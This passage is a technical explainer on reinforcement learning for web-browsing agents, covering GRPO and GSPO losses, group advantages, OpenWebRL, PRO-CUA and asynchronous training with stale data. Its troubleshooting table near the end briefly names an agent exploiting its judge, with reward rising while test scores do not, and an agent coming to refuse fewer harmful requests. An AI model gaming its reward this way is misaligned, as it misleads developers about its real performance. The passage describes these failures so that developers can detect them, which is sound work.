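| *y*ᵢₜₖ | The *k*th token of that response |
| \|*y*ᵢₜ\| | The number of tokens in the response |
| *s*ᵢₜ | What the model received at that step |
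| π_old | The model that made the attempts |
| π_θ | The model with its current weights |
| ε₁, ε₂ | Limits on the ratio, here 0.2 and 0.28 |

The ratio *w* measures how much training has changed a token's probability since the attempt. At first it is 1, so the update is the policy gradient weighted by *A*. The ratio matters once developers make several updates with the same batch, or when rollouts are somewhat stale.

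To keep one batch from changing the model too much, the clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.28 with 1.28. Suppose the model gave a token a probability of 50% during an attempt. Training on that attempt stops raising the probability once it reaches 64% if the attempt succeeded, and stops lowering it once it reaches 40% if the attempt failed.

*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier version of this loss that also divides each attempt's loss by its number of steps. Each response in a 30-step success then counts a third as much as one in a 10-step success. Yang and colleagues left this division out because it makes the model learn less from longer, harder tasks. Without it, long failures also count for more, which may discourage wandering.

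Standard GRPO also penalises the model for drifting from a reference model, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Yang and colleagues omitted both this penalty and the entropy bonus that some developers add to keep the model's actions from losing variety (entropy collapse).

Zheng and colleagues' group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) uses the same advantages but calculates one ratio for a whole response instead of one per token. In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues apply it to whole trajectories, with the ratio (π_θ(τᵢ) / π_old(τᵢ))^(1/|τᵢ|), where |τᵢ| is the trajectory's length. The exponent averages over the tokens, so the ratio stays much closer to 1, and Zheng and colleagues clip it outside the range 0.9997 to 1.0004. They argue that single-token ratios are too noisy, particularly in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some parts of the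 network for each token. In one such model, a single update changed about 10% of the parts that processed the same text. Wang and colleagues chose GSPO because they train mixture-of-experts models. But its benefit may come mainly from clipping whole responses. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio as a weight but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without the weight mostly overlapped on mathematics problems.

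### A group of eight attempts

Suppose an agent attempts the Seattle-to-Boston flight task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)) = √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are therefore

- success: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- failure: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every response in the two successful attempts gets +1.73, and every response in the six failures gets −0.58. The less common outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. False acceptances are therefore especially harmful on hard tasks. If the agent fails all eight attempts but the judge wrongly accepts one, the update strongly reinforces a failure.

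If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group has no effect on the model. For a task with a 5% success rate, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66).

| Success rate on the task | Groups of 5 with no signal | Groups of 8 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 95% | 92% |
| 5% or 95% | 77% | 66% |
| 10% or 90% | 59% | 43% |
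| 30% or 70% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 6% | 1% |

Groups with no signal still use browser time and judge calls, so developers filter tasks by difficulty. When the agent's success rate on each task is between 30% and 70%, the range Amazon AGI Lab favours, at most 6% of groups of eight are expected to give no signal. But a fixed selection of tasks soon becomes outdated because the tasks get easier as the agent improves.

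Yang and colleagues instead filter during training. In each iteration, they collect attempts until they have 48 groups of five attempts with differing rewards, and they discard the rest. Without this filter, the number of useful groups varied between iterations and training became less stable. They collected about 54,000 attempts, but at 240 per iteration, the updates across both training stages would have used about 33,600, so more than a third apparently had no effect on the model.

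### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

The same calculation explains why developers fine-tune on demonstrations first. If fine-tuning raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 10%, the share of groups of eight attempts that provide a training signal rises from 8% to 57%. Reinforcement learning can then raise the success rate further, whereas at 1% it would have few groups to learn from.

When Wei and colleagues skipped supervised fine-tuning, their 3-billion-parameter model started with a success rate of 6.1% and got slightly worse during reinforcement learning. It often wrote incomplete or badly formed actions, so it rarely earned a reward. Yang and colleagues' untuned model completed 32.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks at the start and improved with reinforcement learning, but it stayed about ten points below the version that was fine-tuned first. The difference was largest on hard tasks,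 where reinforcement learning added 22.3 points after fine-tuning and only 2.3 points without it.

More fine-tuning before reinforcement learning is sometimes followed by smaller gains. Yang and colleagues' agent improved more after training on 412 demonstrations than after training on about 1,900, but the larger set was also less carefully selected, so its size may not be the reason. Wei and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned a model on demonstrations with long chains of reasoning. It rose from 24.5% to 30.3% during reinforcement learning, while the ordinary version rose from 20.0% to 33.9%. Both teams suspect that heavy imitation makes a model less able to explore.

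Reinforcement learning may also add little if the agent has already mastered its training tasks. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter agent on MiniWoB's small synthetic web pages. None of the 18 training runs clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning, and higher learning rates made the agent worse.

The paper suggests checking before training whether the agent does better when it samples its actions with some randomness than when it always takes the most probable one. If it doesn't, reinforcement learning will probably add little. The first MolmoWeb did better on WebVoyager with sampling, so by this test it had room to improve.

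### WebRL and WebAgent-R1

The first web agents to benefit substantially from these methods after 2023 read a page's code instead of screenshots. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortage of training tasks by generating new ones from the agent's earlier attempts, and trained a separate model to judge the outcomes. It isn't fully on-policy because it reuses older attempts.

WebAgent-R1, from May 2025, is simpler. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on 9,460 demonstrations and then used GRPO on 647 WebArena tasks, with the benchmark's own programs as the source of reward. To save memory, they replaced the code of earlier pages with a short placeholder. They tested the agents on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 other WebArena tasks:

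| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.0% | 20.6% |
| WebRL | – | 42.4% |
| WebAgent-R1 | 33.9% | 44.8% |

On the larger model, both methods scored roughly twice as high as supervised fine-tuning, which is far more than chance would explain. But WebAgent-R1 completed only four more tasks than WebRL. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) later retested the public WebRL model and got 38.8%, six tasks fewer than in Wei and colleagues' comparison. The ranking of the two methods is therefore uncertain.

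*WEBSERV* (2025) points out that WebAgent-R1 gave each attempt its own browser but let several attempts use the same web server at once. One attempt might then delete a post that another needed, and the second would get a reward of 0 through no fault of the agent. Giving each attempt its own copy of the site, as CUA-Gym does, avoids this problem.

Later work has added rewards for reaching subgoals, switched from page code to screenshots as the agent's input, and moved training from self-hosted sites to the live web. OpenWebRL is the best-documented example of training on live sites.

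### OpenWebRL

Yang and colleagues started with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model. They collected demonstrations from Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model in the same family, which attempted each task four times. GPT-4.1 judged the attempts, and they kept the shortest successful one for each task they selected. They then trained the small model for three epochs on the resulting 412 trajectories from 70 websites.

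Reinforcement learning then used about 2,200 tasks. The main run had 90 iterations of up to 15 steps per attempt and took about 300 hours of computing time on Nvidia B200 chips. A further 50 iterations allowed up to 30 steps per attempt.

An attempt gets a reward of 1 if GPT-4.1 judges it successful based on the final answer, the action history and three recent screenshots. It gets 0 without a judge call if the agent runs out of steps or gives no answer, and −1 if repeated formatting errors end it. When the judge or the training system fails, the software can exclude the attempt from the update so that the model isn't penalized for the failure.

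At each step, OpenWebRL's agent sees only the latest screenshot, but it keeps all its earlier thoughts and actions. It also receives a short text report on what each action did, which the software writes by comparing the page's code before and after. The report can show, for example, that a click had no visible effect or that a form field now contains something different from what the agent typed. MolmoWeb receives no such report. OpenWebRL's agent can also issue several actions at once, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter.

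Each attempt in the main tests had at most 30 steps:

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B starting model | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| 4B after supervised fine-tuning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| 4B, trained with the team's own 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% | 68.3% |
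| 8B starting model | 61.3% | 38.7% | 44.0% | 48.0% |
| 8B after supervised fine-tuning | 66.2% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| 8B after reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 67.0% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
| Teacher (235B) | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The 4-billion-parameter agent outscored its teacher on all three benchmarks, though its 3.3-point lead on Online-Mind2Web could be due to chance. MolmoWeb and the Fara models, which had only supervised fine-tuning, all scored below their teachers. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make an agent perform better than the demonstrations it learned from.

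On each benchmark, the agent trained with reinforcement learning also did better than the fine-tuned model at every number of attempts tested, and it completed over 90% of tasks at least once in four attempts. So reinforcement learning probably did more than make the agent reliable on tasks it could already do sometimes, although four attempts also give a lenient judge more chances to accept a failure.

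Doubling the model's size barely improved results, possibly because many of the remaining failures had little to do with the model's ability. Yang and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks by several versions of their agents. Blocked pages, loading problems and similar obstacles caused 51 failures. Another 27 came from faulty reasoning or missing knowledge, often because the agent overlooked one of several conditions. Clicking the wrong thing or misreading the page caused 13, and the other nine involved unclear tasks or judge errors. Obstacles were probably rarer in the main tests, which used a commercial browser service that solves CAPTCHAs.

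### What mattered in OpenWebRL's design

To test how much each part of the context helps, Yang and colleagues changed one part at a time and repeated reinforcement learning with a 15-step limit:

| Change | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% |
| Two screenshots instead of one | 68.2% | 65.3% | 59.3% |
| No text reports on actions | 64.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |
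| No earlier thoughts | 55.5% | 41.3% | 54.7% |

A second screenshot didn't help and increased the computing time from about 240 to 400 GPU hours. The agent's earlier thoughts mattered most. Without them, it scored lower on two of the benchmarks than it had before reinforcement learning. Part of that drop may have occurred because supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to expect those thoughts.

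OpenCUA found no benefit from including earlier thoughts, but its agents could see three screenshots. When an agent sees only one screenshot, its notes are the main record of prices and dates from earlier pages.

Two passes over each batch worked best, while one gave slow progress. With three, the training reward stayed high, but the test score peaked early and then fell, probably because the model had moved too far from the one that made the attempts. Starting with a 30-step limit instead of working up to it gave a worse score on WebVoyager (66.7%) and about the same scores as a 15-step limit on the other two benchmarks.

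Yang and colleagues also compared GRPO with an online form of rejection sampling, which fine-tunes on the successes in each new batch. The rejection-sampling agent's test score fell below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. Learning only from successes can work, though, since Bai and colleagues got good results in WebGym with essentially the same rejection-sampling method. Yang and colleagues' agent may have overfit by repeatedly imitating successes on the same 2,200 tasks, whereas Bai and colleagues had more than a hundred times as many. The OpenWebRL comparison also left out the filter for useful groups, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from learning from failures.

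### How the agent's behaviour changed

During reinforcement learning, OpenWebRL's agent wrote more per step but needed fewer steps. On average, steps per task fell from 14.0 to 8.9, and the text per attempt fell from 10,900 to 7,900 tokens.

Yang and colleagues searched the agent's thoughts for phrases typical of four kinds of reasoning: summarising earlier attempts, diagnosing obstacles, planning another try and checking the task's conditions. The share of steps with a summary rose from 14.5% to 21.4%, and the share with a diagnosis from 14.2% to 23.7%. These steps also became much longer. Steps with a summary grew from an average of 332 tokens to 542, while steps with none of the four patterns grew only from 282 to 325.

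Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to reason more at important steps. All four patterns were already present early in training, so reinforcement learning strengthened them rather than creating new ones. The phrase search is crude, though, and can't show whether the extra reasoning caused the higher scores. Some of the extra reasoning may just reflect how often live sites block the agent.

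The agent may also need fewer steps partly because it combines more actions in each one. In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues found that their agents learned to do this during reinforcement learning without specific encouragement, which shortened trajectories by 33% to 45% with no loss in performance.

### Crediting the right action

All of these agents learn from a single reward at the end of each attempt. Suppose one of the six failed flight searches took 30 steps and went wrong at step 8, when the agent selected April instead of March. All 30 responses get an advantage of −0.58, including the seven correct ones before the mistake.

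GRPO can still work because the same correct steps also appear in successful attempts. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds in 75% of attempts where it opens the correct month, in none where it opens the wrong one, and in 60% overall. The reward therefore averages 0.15 above the baseline when the agent opens the correct month and 0.60 below it when the agent opens the wrong one. If a choice doesn't affect the outcome, its average difference from the baseline is zero, so the updates to it cancel out over enough attempts.

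Longer tasks require more attempts to show which actions affected the outcome. If the random effects of different steps are independent and about equally large, their combined noise grows with the square root of the number of steps. The number of attempts needed grows with the square of that noise, so a single decisive click needs about three times as many attempts to stand out in a 30-step task as in a 10-step task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, for this reason describes credit assignment, or working out which actions deserve credit, as the field's central technical problem.

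One solution is to compare the results of different actions in the same situation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, warn that such comparisons can mislead because the result also depends on what happens afterwards. A correct click looks bad if the agent makes an unrelated mistake later. Their method gives a comparison less weight when the results vary mostly because of later events. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead gives more weight to credit for individual steps where the model's response was more uncertain. Both methods improved success rates in simulated environments such as the online shop WebShop, but these are far simpler than live websites.

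### PRO-CUA and rewards for single steps

Another solution is to have a model grade each action. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, do this with a process reward model, which judges single steps instead of whole attempts. Training alternates between two phases:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, with up to 20 steps each. The software saves what the agent saw at every step of the attempts that it finished, even if the final answer was wrong.
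2. For each saved situation, the agent proposes several new actions. The process reward model marks each as correct or incorrect, and GRPO updates the agent by comparing the proposals. The software doesn't carry out any of them, so this phase needs no browser.

The updated agent returns to the first phase, for ten rounds in total. The advantages work as before, except that each group now consists of proposed actions in one situation. If the agent is looking at a calendar and two of eight proposed actions select the right month, those two get +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Failed attempts are useful too, because they lead the agent into situations where it needs to recover.

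He et al. trained two Qwen3-VL models without demonstrations and compared PRO-CUA with repeated rejection sampling and a second method. Like PRO-CUA, the second method used GRPO on single steps, but it rewarded an action only if that action matched the one from a successful attempt.

| Model and training | WebVoyager | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B starting model | 27.5% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
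| 4B, rejection sampling | 29.7% | 26.4% | 23.7% |
| 4B, matching actions | 34.7% | 27.8% | 29.9% |
| 4B, PRO-CUA | 42.4% | 34.7% | 28.8% |
| 8B starting model | 25.6% | 20.8% | 12.2% |
| 8B, rejection sampling | 31.8% | 23.6% | 26.9% |
| 8B, matching actions | 33.8% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| 8B, PRO-CUA | 43.2% | 30.6% | 28.2% |

PRO-CUA's lead is largest on WebVoyager, whose tasks most resemble its training tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, it did about as well as action matching. Most of its advantage on WebVoyager seems to come from using failed attempts. When He and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on situations from successful attempts, it scored between 36.6% and 36.8% with the process reward model, about two points more than with action matching. The full method, which also uses situations from failed attempts, reached 42.4%.

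The process reward model may be wrong, because it has to predict what an action will do without the software ever carrying it out. The WebSTAR experiments showed that people often disagree with a model's judgments of single steps.

He and colleagues argue that GRPO tolerates such errors because it uses only reward differences within a group and averages over many updates. As evidence, they trained agents with two different process reward models. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the proposed actions and Qwen3-VL-4B over 70%, yet the resulting agents scored almost the same.

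That result shows that general leniency does little harm, since it raises all the rewards in a group alike. Consistent mistakes could still do damage. If the process reward model always mistakes a "Clear filters" button for "Apply filters", averaging won't help, and training will teach the agent to click the wrong button. A series of reasonable steps can also end in a wrong answer. Developers could catch some of these errors by running a sample of the approved actions on a copy of the site and checking what happens.

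PRO-CUA's results don't show whether grading each step works better than giving a single reward at the end, because He and colleagues didn't compare the method with GRPO on whole attempts. OpenWebRL's scores are much higher, but its agent started from a different version of the model, had supervised fine-tuning and received text reports on its actions.

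## Running rollouts and updates at the same time

The simplest form of on-policy reinforcement learning alternates between rollouts and updates. When the rollouts take place on websites, this schedule leaves much of the hardware idle. Asynchronous training avoids this by running rollouts and updates at the same time, but the model then learns from rollouts that slightly older versions of it produced.

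### Why web rollouts waste hardware

Pages load slowly, and some attempts take much longer than others. Suppose eight browsers attempt the flight task at the same time. Seven finish in 3 minutes, while the eighth gets stuck in a date picker and takes 12. If the update has to wait for all eight, the batch occupies 8 × 12 = 96 browser-minutes but uses only 7 × 3 + 12 = 33 (about 34%). If no browser runs during a 4-minute update afterward, the share falls to 26%. The GPUs that run the model are also underused, because they serve a single browser for nine of the 12 minutes.

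Some systems also wait at every step. They load the next page in every browser, send all the screenshots to the model together, and wait for the slowest browser before any can continue. Bai and colleagues explain in WebGym that the CPUs that run the browsers and the GPUs then alternate between being overloaded and idle.

WebGym's rollout system removes both kinds of waiting. The browsers run on CPU machines, and a separate program runs the model on GPUs. Each screenshot goes to the model as soon as its page is ready, and a new attempt starts as soon as there is room. In the eight-browser example, where the average attempt takes just over 4 minutes, this would allow about 23 attempts instead of eight in 12 minutes.

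Bai and colleagues measured how long WebGym took to collect 1,800 attempts, averaging 13.2 steps each, on 24 Nvidia H100 GPUs. With 64 CPUs, it took 48.6 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for a synchronous system. With 128 CPUs, it took about 30 minutes, and adding more barely helped because the GPUs had become the bottleneck. They report an overall speed-up of four to five times.

That figure covers only rollouts. WebGym's training runs alternated between rollouts and updates, so training as a whole sped up by less. Suppose one round needs 80 minutes of rollouts and a 20-minute update. Making the rollouts five times faster cuts the round from 100 minutes to 36, a 2.8-fold speed-up. If rollouts and updates also overlap, a round takes as long as the slower of the two, which is the 20-minute update.

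### The parts of an asynchronous system

A fully asynchronous system has six parts, each working at its own pace:

| Part | Job | What can slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Browser pool | Runs many attempts at once | Slow pages, limits on requests to a site |
| Inference server | Runs the policy on GPUs and returns a thought and an action for each screenshot | Too many browsers for the GPUs |
| Judge queue | Holds finished attempts until the judge has scored them | Several judge calls per attempt |
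| Trajectory buffer | Stores scored attempts until the trainer needs them | Large screenshots |
| Trainer | Updates the weights on its own GPUs | Long attempts, large batches |
| Weight transfer | Copies new weights to the inference server | Large models, slow connections |

Suppose the inference server is running version 40 of the policy when a browser starts the flight task. For every response, the server records the probability of each token and the policy version that generated the response. After step 7, the trainer finishes an update and version 41 replaces version 40 on the server. The flight site is still open in the browser, so the attempt continues, and version 41 chooses steps 8 to 12.

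When the attempt ends, the browser starts another task and the judge scores the finished one. The attempt then waits in the buffer until the other seven attempts at the same task are done, because GRPO uses the average reward of the group. Meanwhile the trainer produces version 42. It then uses the complete group, along with others, to produce version 43.

*AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds such a system on top of WebGym. It keeps hundreds of browser sessions running, whereas WebGym set them up again for every round. It also passes around short references to screenshots instead of the images themselves. An attempt can include dozens of large images, and hundreds of attempts run at once, so passing all the images through the machines' shared memory would fill it and make the software fall back on much slower disks.

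ByteDance built similar infrastructure on a larger scale, mainly for agents that work across desktops, phones and browsers. Its *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes several thousand virtual machines running Windows, Ubuntu and Android. A central manager tracks which machine belongs to which task and reclaims machines when their tasks finish, fail or time out. The trainer starts an update once enough attempts have finished, leaving unfinished ones in the pool for later updates. The machines keep their state between actions, so a long task doesn't have to start again.

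UI-TARS-2 also uses PPO rather than GRPO. PPO's baseline comes from a critic, so in principle the trainer can use each attempt as soon as it finishes. GRPO computes its baseline from a group of attempts at the same task, so seven quick attempts may have to wait for a slow eighth. The browsers can do other work during that time, but the seven finished attempts become more out of date as the model is updated.

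### How much time it saves

AsyncWebRL collected about 3,100 attempts an hour when training 8-billion-parameter agents, 2.4 to 2.9 times as many as WebGym's 1,050 to 1,300. Bai and colleagues also spread the inference server over several machines and sped up weight transfer, so only part of the gain comes from overlapping rollouts and updates. WebGym already has faster rollouts than a system that waits at every step, so the gain over such a system would be larger.

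Ai2 also trained MolmoWeb 2 asynchronously. According to Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026), an AI-written French summary of Ai2's announcement, this made each training step about three times faster. MolmoWeb 2's judge scores each attempt in a single call, which should help keep its queue short, while WebGym's judge first selects the relevant screenshots and then checks the criteria one by one.

A faster training step doesn't speed up learning by the same factor if older data makes each step less useful. If asynchronous training ran each step three times as fast but needed 20% more steps to reach the same success rate, it would be only 2.5 times as fast overall.

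When agents train on live websites, the sites can limit how fast training runs. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained agents that research questions through text searches rather than a browser. Each attempt spent 186 seconds waiting for live search results, compared with 0.8 seconds when the searches ran on a local collection of pages. Because the number of live searches was also limited, adding GPUs beyond a certain point no longer sped up training. Agents trained on the local collection did as well on live search as agents trained on live search. So for some tasks, training on a copy of the websites may save more time than improving the training system.

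### Learning from an older policy

Staleness is the number of weight updates between the version that produced an action and the version the trainer is about to update. In the flight example, the trainer is updating version 42, so steps 1 to 7 have a staleness of 2 and steps 8 to 12 have a staleness of 1. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this delay into generation and waiting. Here, one update happened while the agent was working on the task and another while the attempt waited in the buffer.

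The number of updates during an attempt is roughly its duration divided by the time between updates, so a 12-minute attempt spans about three updates if the trainer finishes one every 4 minutes. The number of updates while a finished attempt waits in the buffer is roughly the number of attempts ahead of it divided by the batch size, so with 256 attempts ahead and batches of 128, it waits for two updates.

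Strictly speaking, training is on-policy only if the attempts come from the same version of the model that is being updated. By this definition, asynchronous training is off-policy, and Bai and colleagues describe AsyncWebRL that way. Ordinary GRPO often isn't strictly on-policy either. OpenWebRL, for example, passes over each batch twice, and the weights have already changed by the second pass. Many developers therefore also call training on-policy if the data comes from a very recent version. This looser meaning is useful because attempts from two updates ago contain much the same mistakes as the current model makes, while a teacher's demonstrations do not.

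### Correcting for staleness

The usual correction is the clipped importance ratio *w* from the GRPO loss. In asynchronous training, this ratio compares the model being trained with the older version that generated each token (*COPC*, 2026).

With stale data, clipping this ratio can block useful updates. Suppose version 40 gave a token a probability of 50% and the agent went on to succeed. Two updates later, version 42 gives the same token a probability of 66%, so the ratio is already 0.66 / 0.50 = 1.32 before the new update begins. This is above OpenWebRL's upper limit of 1.28, so the clip stops the trainer from making the token any more likely.

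AsyncWebRL avoids this with a method from a 2021 paper by Hilton and colleagues, which splits the ratio in two:

*w*_lag = π_start / π_old

*w*_new = π_θ / π_start

Here π_old is the version that wrote the token, π_start is the model at the start of the current update, and π_θ is the model as the update changes it. For an attempt with advantage *A*, each token contributes

*w*_lag · min(*w*_new *A*, clip(*w*_new, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂) *A*)

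to the objective. Only *w*_new is clipped, and it always starts at 1. In the example, *w*_lag is 1.32, so the token counts for 32% more than a fresh one would. With the same limit of 1.28, the update can now raise the token's probability from 66% to about 84%.

When Bai and colleagues clipped the combined ratio instead, the clip affected about twice as many tokens at the start of training, and the reward rose much more slowly.

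This correction is incomplete because it adjusts for how likely a response is on a given page but not for how likely the current model is to reach that page. A full correction would multiply the ratios of all earlier tokens, and such products quickly become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens in an attempt had a ratio of 1.005, the product would be about 147, and that attempt could dominate the batch.

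*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this trade-off. Clipping the ratios of whole attempts keeps the updates from becoming too noisy but also biases them. The paper's method scales down a group of attempts only when the group's average ratio is too high, and its bias disappears as groups get larger. Browser agents often train on groups of only five or eight attempts, so more of the bias may remain.

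### Limiting staleness and discarding old data

Developers usually limit staleness as well as correct for it. AsyncWebRL allows data to be at most two updates old. AReaL, an earlier system for training language models to reason, allowed four updates for coding and eight for mathematics. Bai and colleagues explain that a browser agent writes much shorter responses than a reasoning model, so rollouts are fast relative to updates and the data has less time to become stale.

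The data in AsyncWebRL was fairly fresh, with an average staleness of about 1.5 updates per token and a maximum of about 2. Since staleness is a whole number, roughly half of the tokens or more must have been at the maximum.

A system can stay within the limit by starting fewer new attempts when the buffer is full or by discarding the oldest data. Discarding wastes browser time, and a simple age limit mostly removes long attempts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* proposes a more selective rule that discards more attempts as the buffer fills. To choose which ones to discard, the rule counts waiting time in full but adjusts generation time according to how much the policy has changed on the earlier part of the attempt. A long attempt can therefore be kept if the updates made little difference to it.

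Another option is to keep old data but learn from it more cautiously. *Stale but Stable* (2026) applies a tighter clipping limit to the tokens in each batch whose probabilities have changed the most. It keeps the normal limit for the other tokens and for updates that move a token's probability back towards its old value. This avoids a single limit that is too strict for most tokens or too loose for the stalest ones.

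Even with these precautions, stale data may reduce what the model learns from each attempt. Bai and colleagues tested AsyncWebRL with a loss similar to WebGym's, which learns only from successes. The agent's success rate on unseen sites peaked at 39.3%, compared with 42.9% for WebGym's synchronous training. Bai and colleagues attribute the difference to the correction for stale data. However, AsyncWebRL's result comes from a single run, the two losses weren't identical, and the difference has a standard error of about two points, so the true effect could be close to zero.

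AsyncWebRL reached 45.4% with GRPO. GRPO probably explains the gain, since the same system scored lower without it. Learning slightly less from each attempt matters little if the system collects more than twice as many attempts in the same time.

### When two programs give different probabilities

The importance ratio can differ from 1 even when the data isn't stale. The inference server and the trainer usually run different software, one designed to generate text quickly and the other to calculate gradients. *Stale but Stable* lists three sources of disagreement: different low-level code for the same calculation, low-precision arithmetic, and mixture-of-experts models, where the two programs may send a token through different parts of the network. If the server gives a token a probability of 50% and the trainer calculates 48% with the same weights, the ratio is 0.96 before any update. For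 browser agents, resizing screenshots differently in the two programs would have a similar effect.

Developers should therefore save the probabilities that the inference server calculated when it chose each action. If the trainer recalculates them later with the old weights, the ratio corrects for staleness but not for differences between the server's and trainer's calculations.

A developer can separate the two effects by generating a batch of attempts and having the trainer calculate their probabilities with the same weights that generated them. The ratios should all be close to 1, and any spread comes from the software. If the spread is already wide, reducing staleness won't solve the problem.

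GSPO needs particular care here because its clipping range is so narrow. Random differences between the trainer's and the server's probabilities mostly average out over a long response, but if the trainer's were consistently 0.1% lower, GSPO's ratio would be 0.999, below the lower limit of 0.9997 that Zheng and colleagues used.

### What to monitor

A developer should record how much time each browser spends loading a page, waiting for the model or waiting for a new task. A single figure for "busy" browsers can mislead, because a browser waiting for the model still has an attempt open and so can be counted as busy. In WebGym's tests, browsers were left waiting for the model once the GPUs became the bottleneck, and adding more browsers would only have lengthened the queue.

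The share of data that is stale shows very little about how old the data is. *Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (2026) includes GRPO runs on the simulated shop WebShop with different delays. With a delay of one update, 99% of the groups were stale, compared with 92% for a delay of eight updates, even though the data in the second run was far older. Its share was lower because the first eight updates had no old data to use. A histogram of staleness per token is much more informative, especially if it separates the staleness added during generation from the staleness added while data waits for the trainer. A smaller buffer, fewer browsers or a faster trainer can shorten long waits, while faster pages or tighter step limits can shorten generation.

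Larger batches also reduce measured staleness, because updates become less frequent. But staleness is measured by the number of updates, regardless of how much each one changes the model, so the same limit can allow different amounts of change at different batch sizes. In AsyncWebRL, training with batches of 32 attempts progressed faster at first than with batches of 128 but was less steady, and after about ten hours the two runs had similar scores.

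**Clipped tokens.** In AsyncWebRL, clipping affected about 0.3% of tokens. A sudden rise in this share suggests that the updates are too large or, if the developer clips the combined ratio, that the data has become too old. With the split ratio, *w*_new doesn't measure staleness, so the developer also needs to watch the spread of *w*_lag. Since *w*_new starts at 1, any clipping before the weights have changed points to a bug.

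Short attempts reach the trainer first. In the eight-browser example, if each browser starts a new attempt whenever it finishes one, about 18 attempts finish in the first nine minutes, all of them short. This bias fades as the long attempts arrive, but it becomes permanent if the system discards them for being stale. With an update every 4 minutes and a staleness limit of two updates, the first steps of a 12-minute attempt would always be too old by the time it finished.

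Discarding long attempts also distorts the rewards. When AsyncWebRL's training began, failures averaged 12.5 steps and successes 5.1, so a rule that removes long attempts removes mostly failures. Suppose a group has three successes and five failures, and the system discards three of the failures for taking too long. The average reward rises from 0.375 to 0.6, and the advantage of each success falls from 1.29 to 0.82. The model also learns nothing from the discarded attempts, which may be the ones where it took the most needless steps. On a shopping-list task that takes 50 steps, the same rule could remove every success.

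Developers can detect this by comparing the length, success rate and task type of the attempts started in the browsers against those of the attempts the trainer used. If long attempts are missing, the safest fix is usually a step limit high enough for competent attempts to finish. An attempt that reaches the limit then counts as a failure and stays in its group, as in OpenWebRL, instead of being dropped.

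The loss can also favour long failures if it is divided by the number of steps, as in WebAgent-R1. In AsyncWebRL's setting, this would weaken the penalty on each token of a typical failure by a factor of about 2.4 relative to a typical success. Bai and colleagues compared dividing by the number of steps with dividing by a constant. Test scores were about the same, but with the constant the agent took fewer steps and wrote less at each one. The total time per training step fell by 18% to 19% over the run with the constant, compared with 4% to 5% with the number of steps.

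## What goes wrong in training and how it shows

A training run can produce a worse agent even when rollouts are fast and the data is fresh. The logs usually show some sign of this, but the reward curve alone can be misleading because reward keeps rising in some of the worst cases.

| What the developer sees | Likely cause | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward levels off while entropy falls | The agent has stopped varying its actions | Run the same tasks eight times and compare the routes |
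| Reward rises but test scores don't | The agent exploits the judge | Have people check a sample of accepted attempts |
| Success drops suddenly on one site | The site has changed or blocks the agent | Run an older version of the agent on that site |
| The agent refuses fewer harmful requests | Training rewards only completed tasks | Test every checkpoint on the same harmful requests |

### Entropy collapse

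Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, so an agent varies its actions less as it learns. This is fine when only one choice is correct, such as entering 12 March rather than 12 April when the user asked for March. It becomes a problem, known as entropy collapse, when the agent also stops trying alternatives it still needs.

Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

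*H* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

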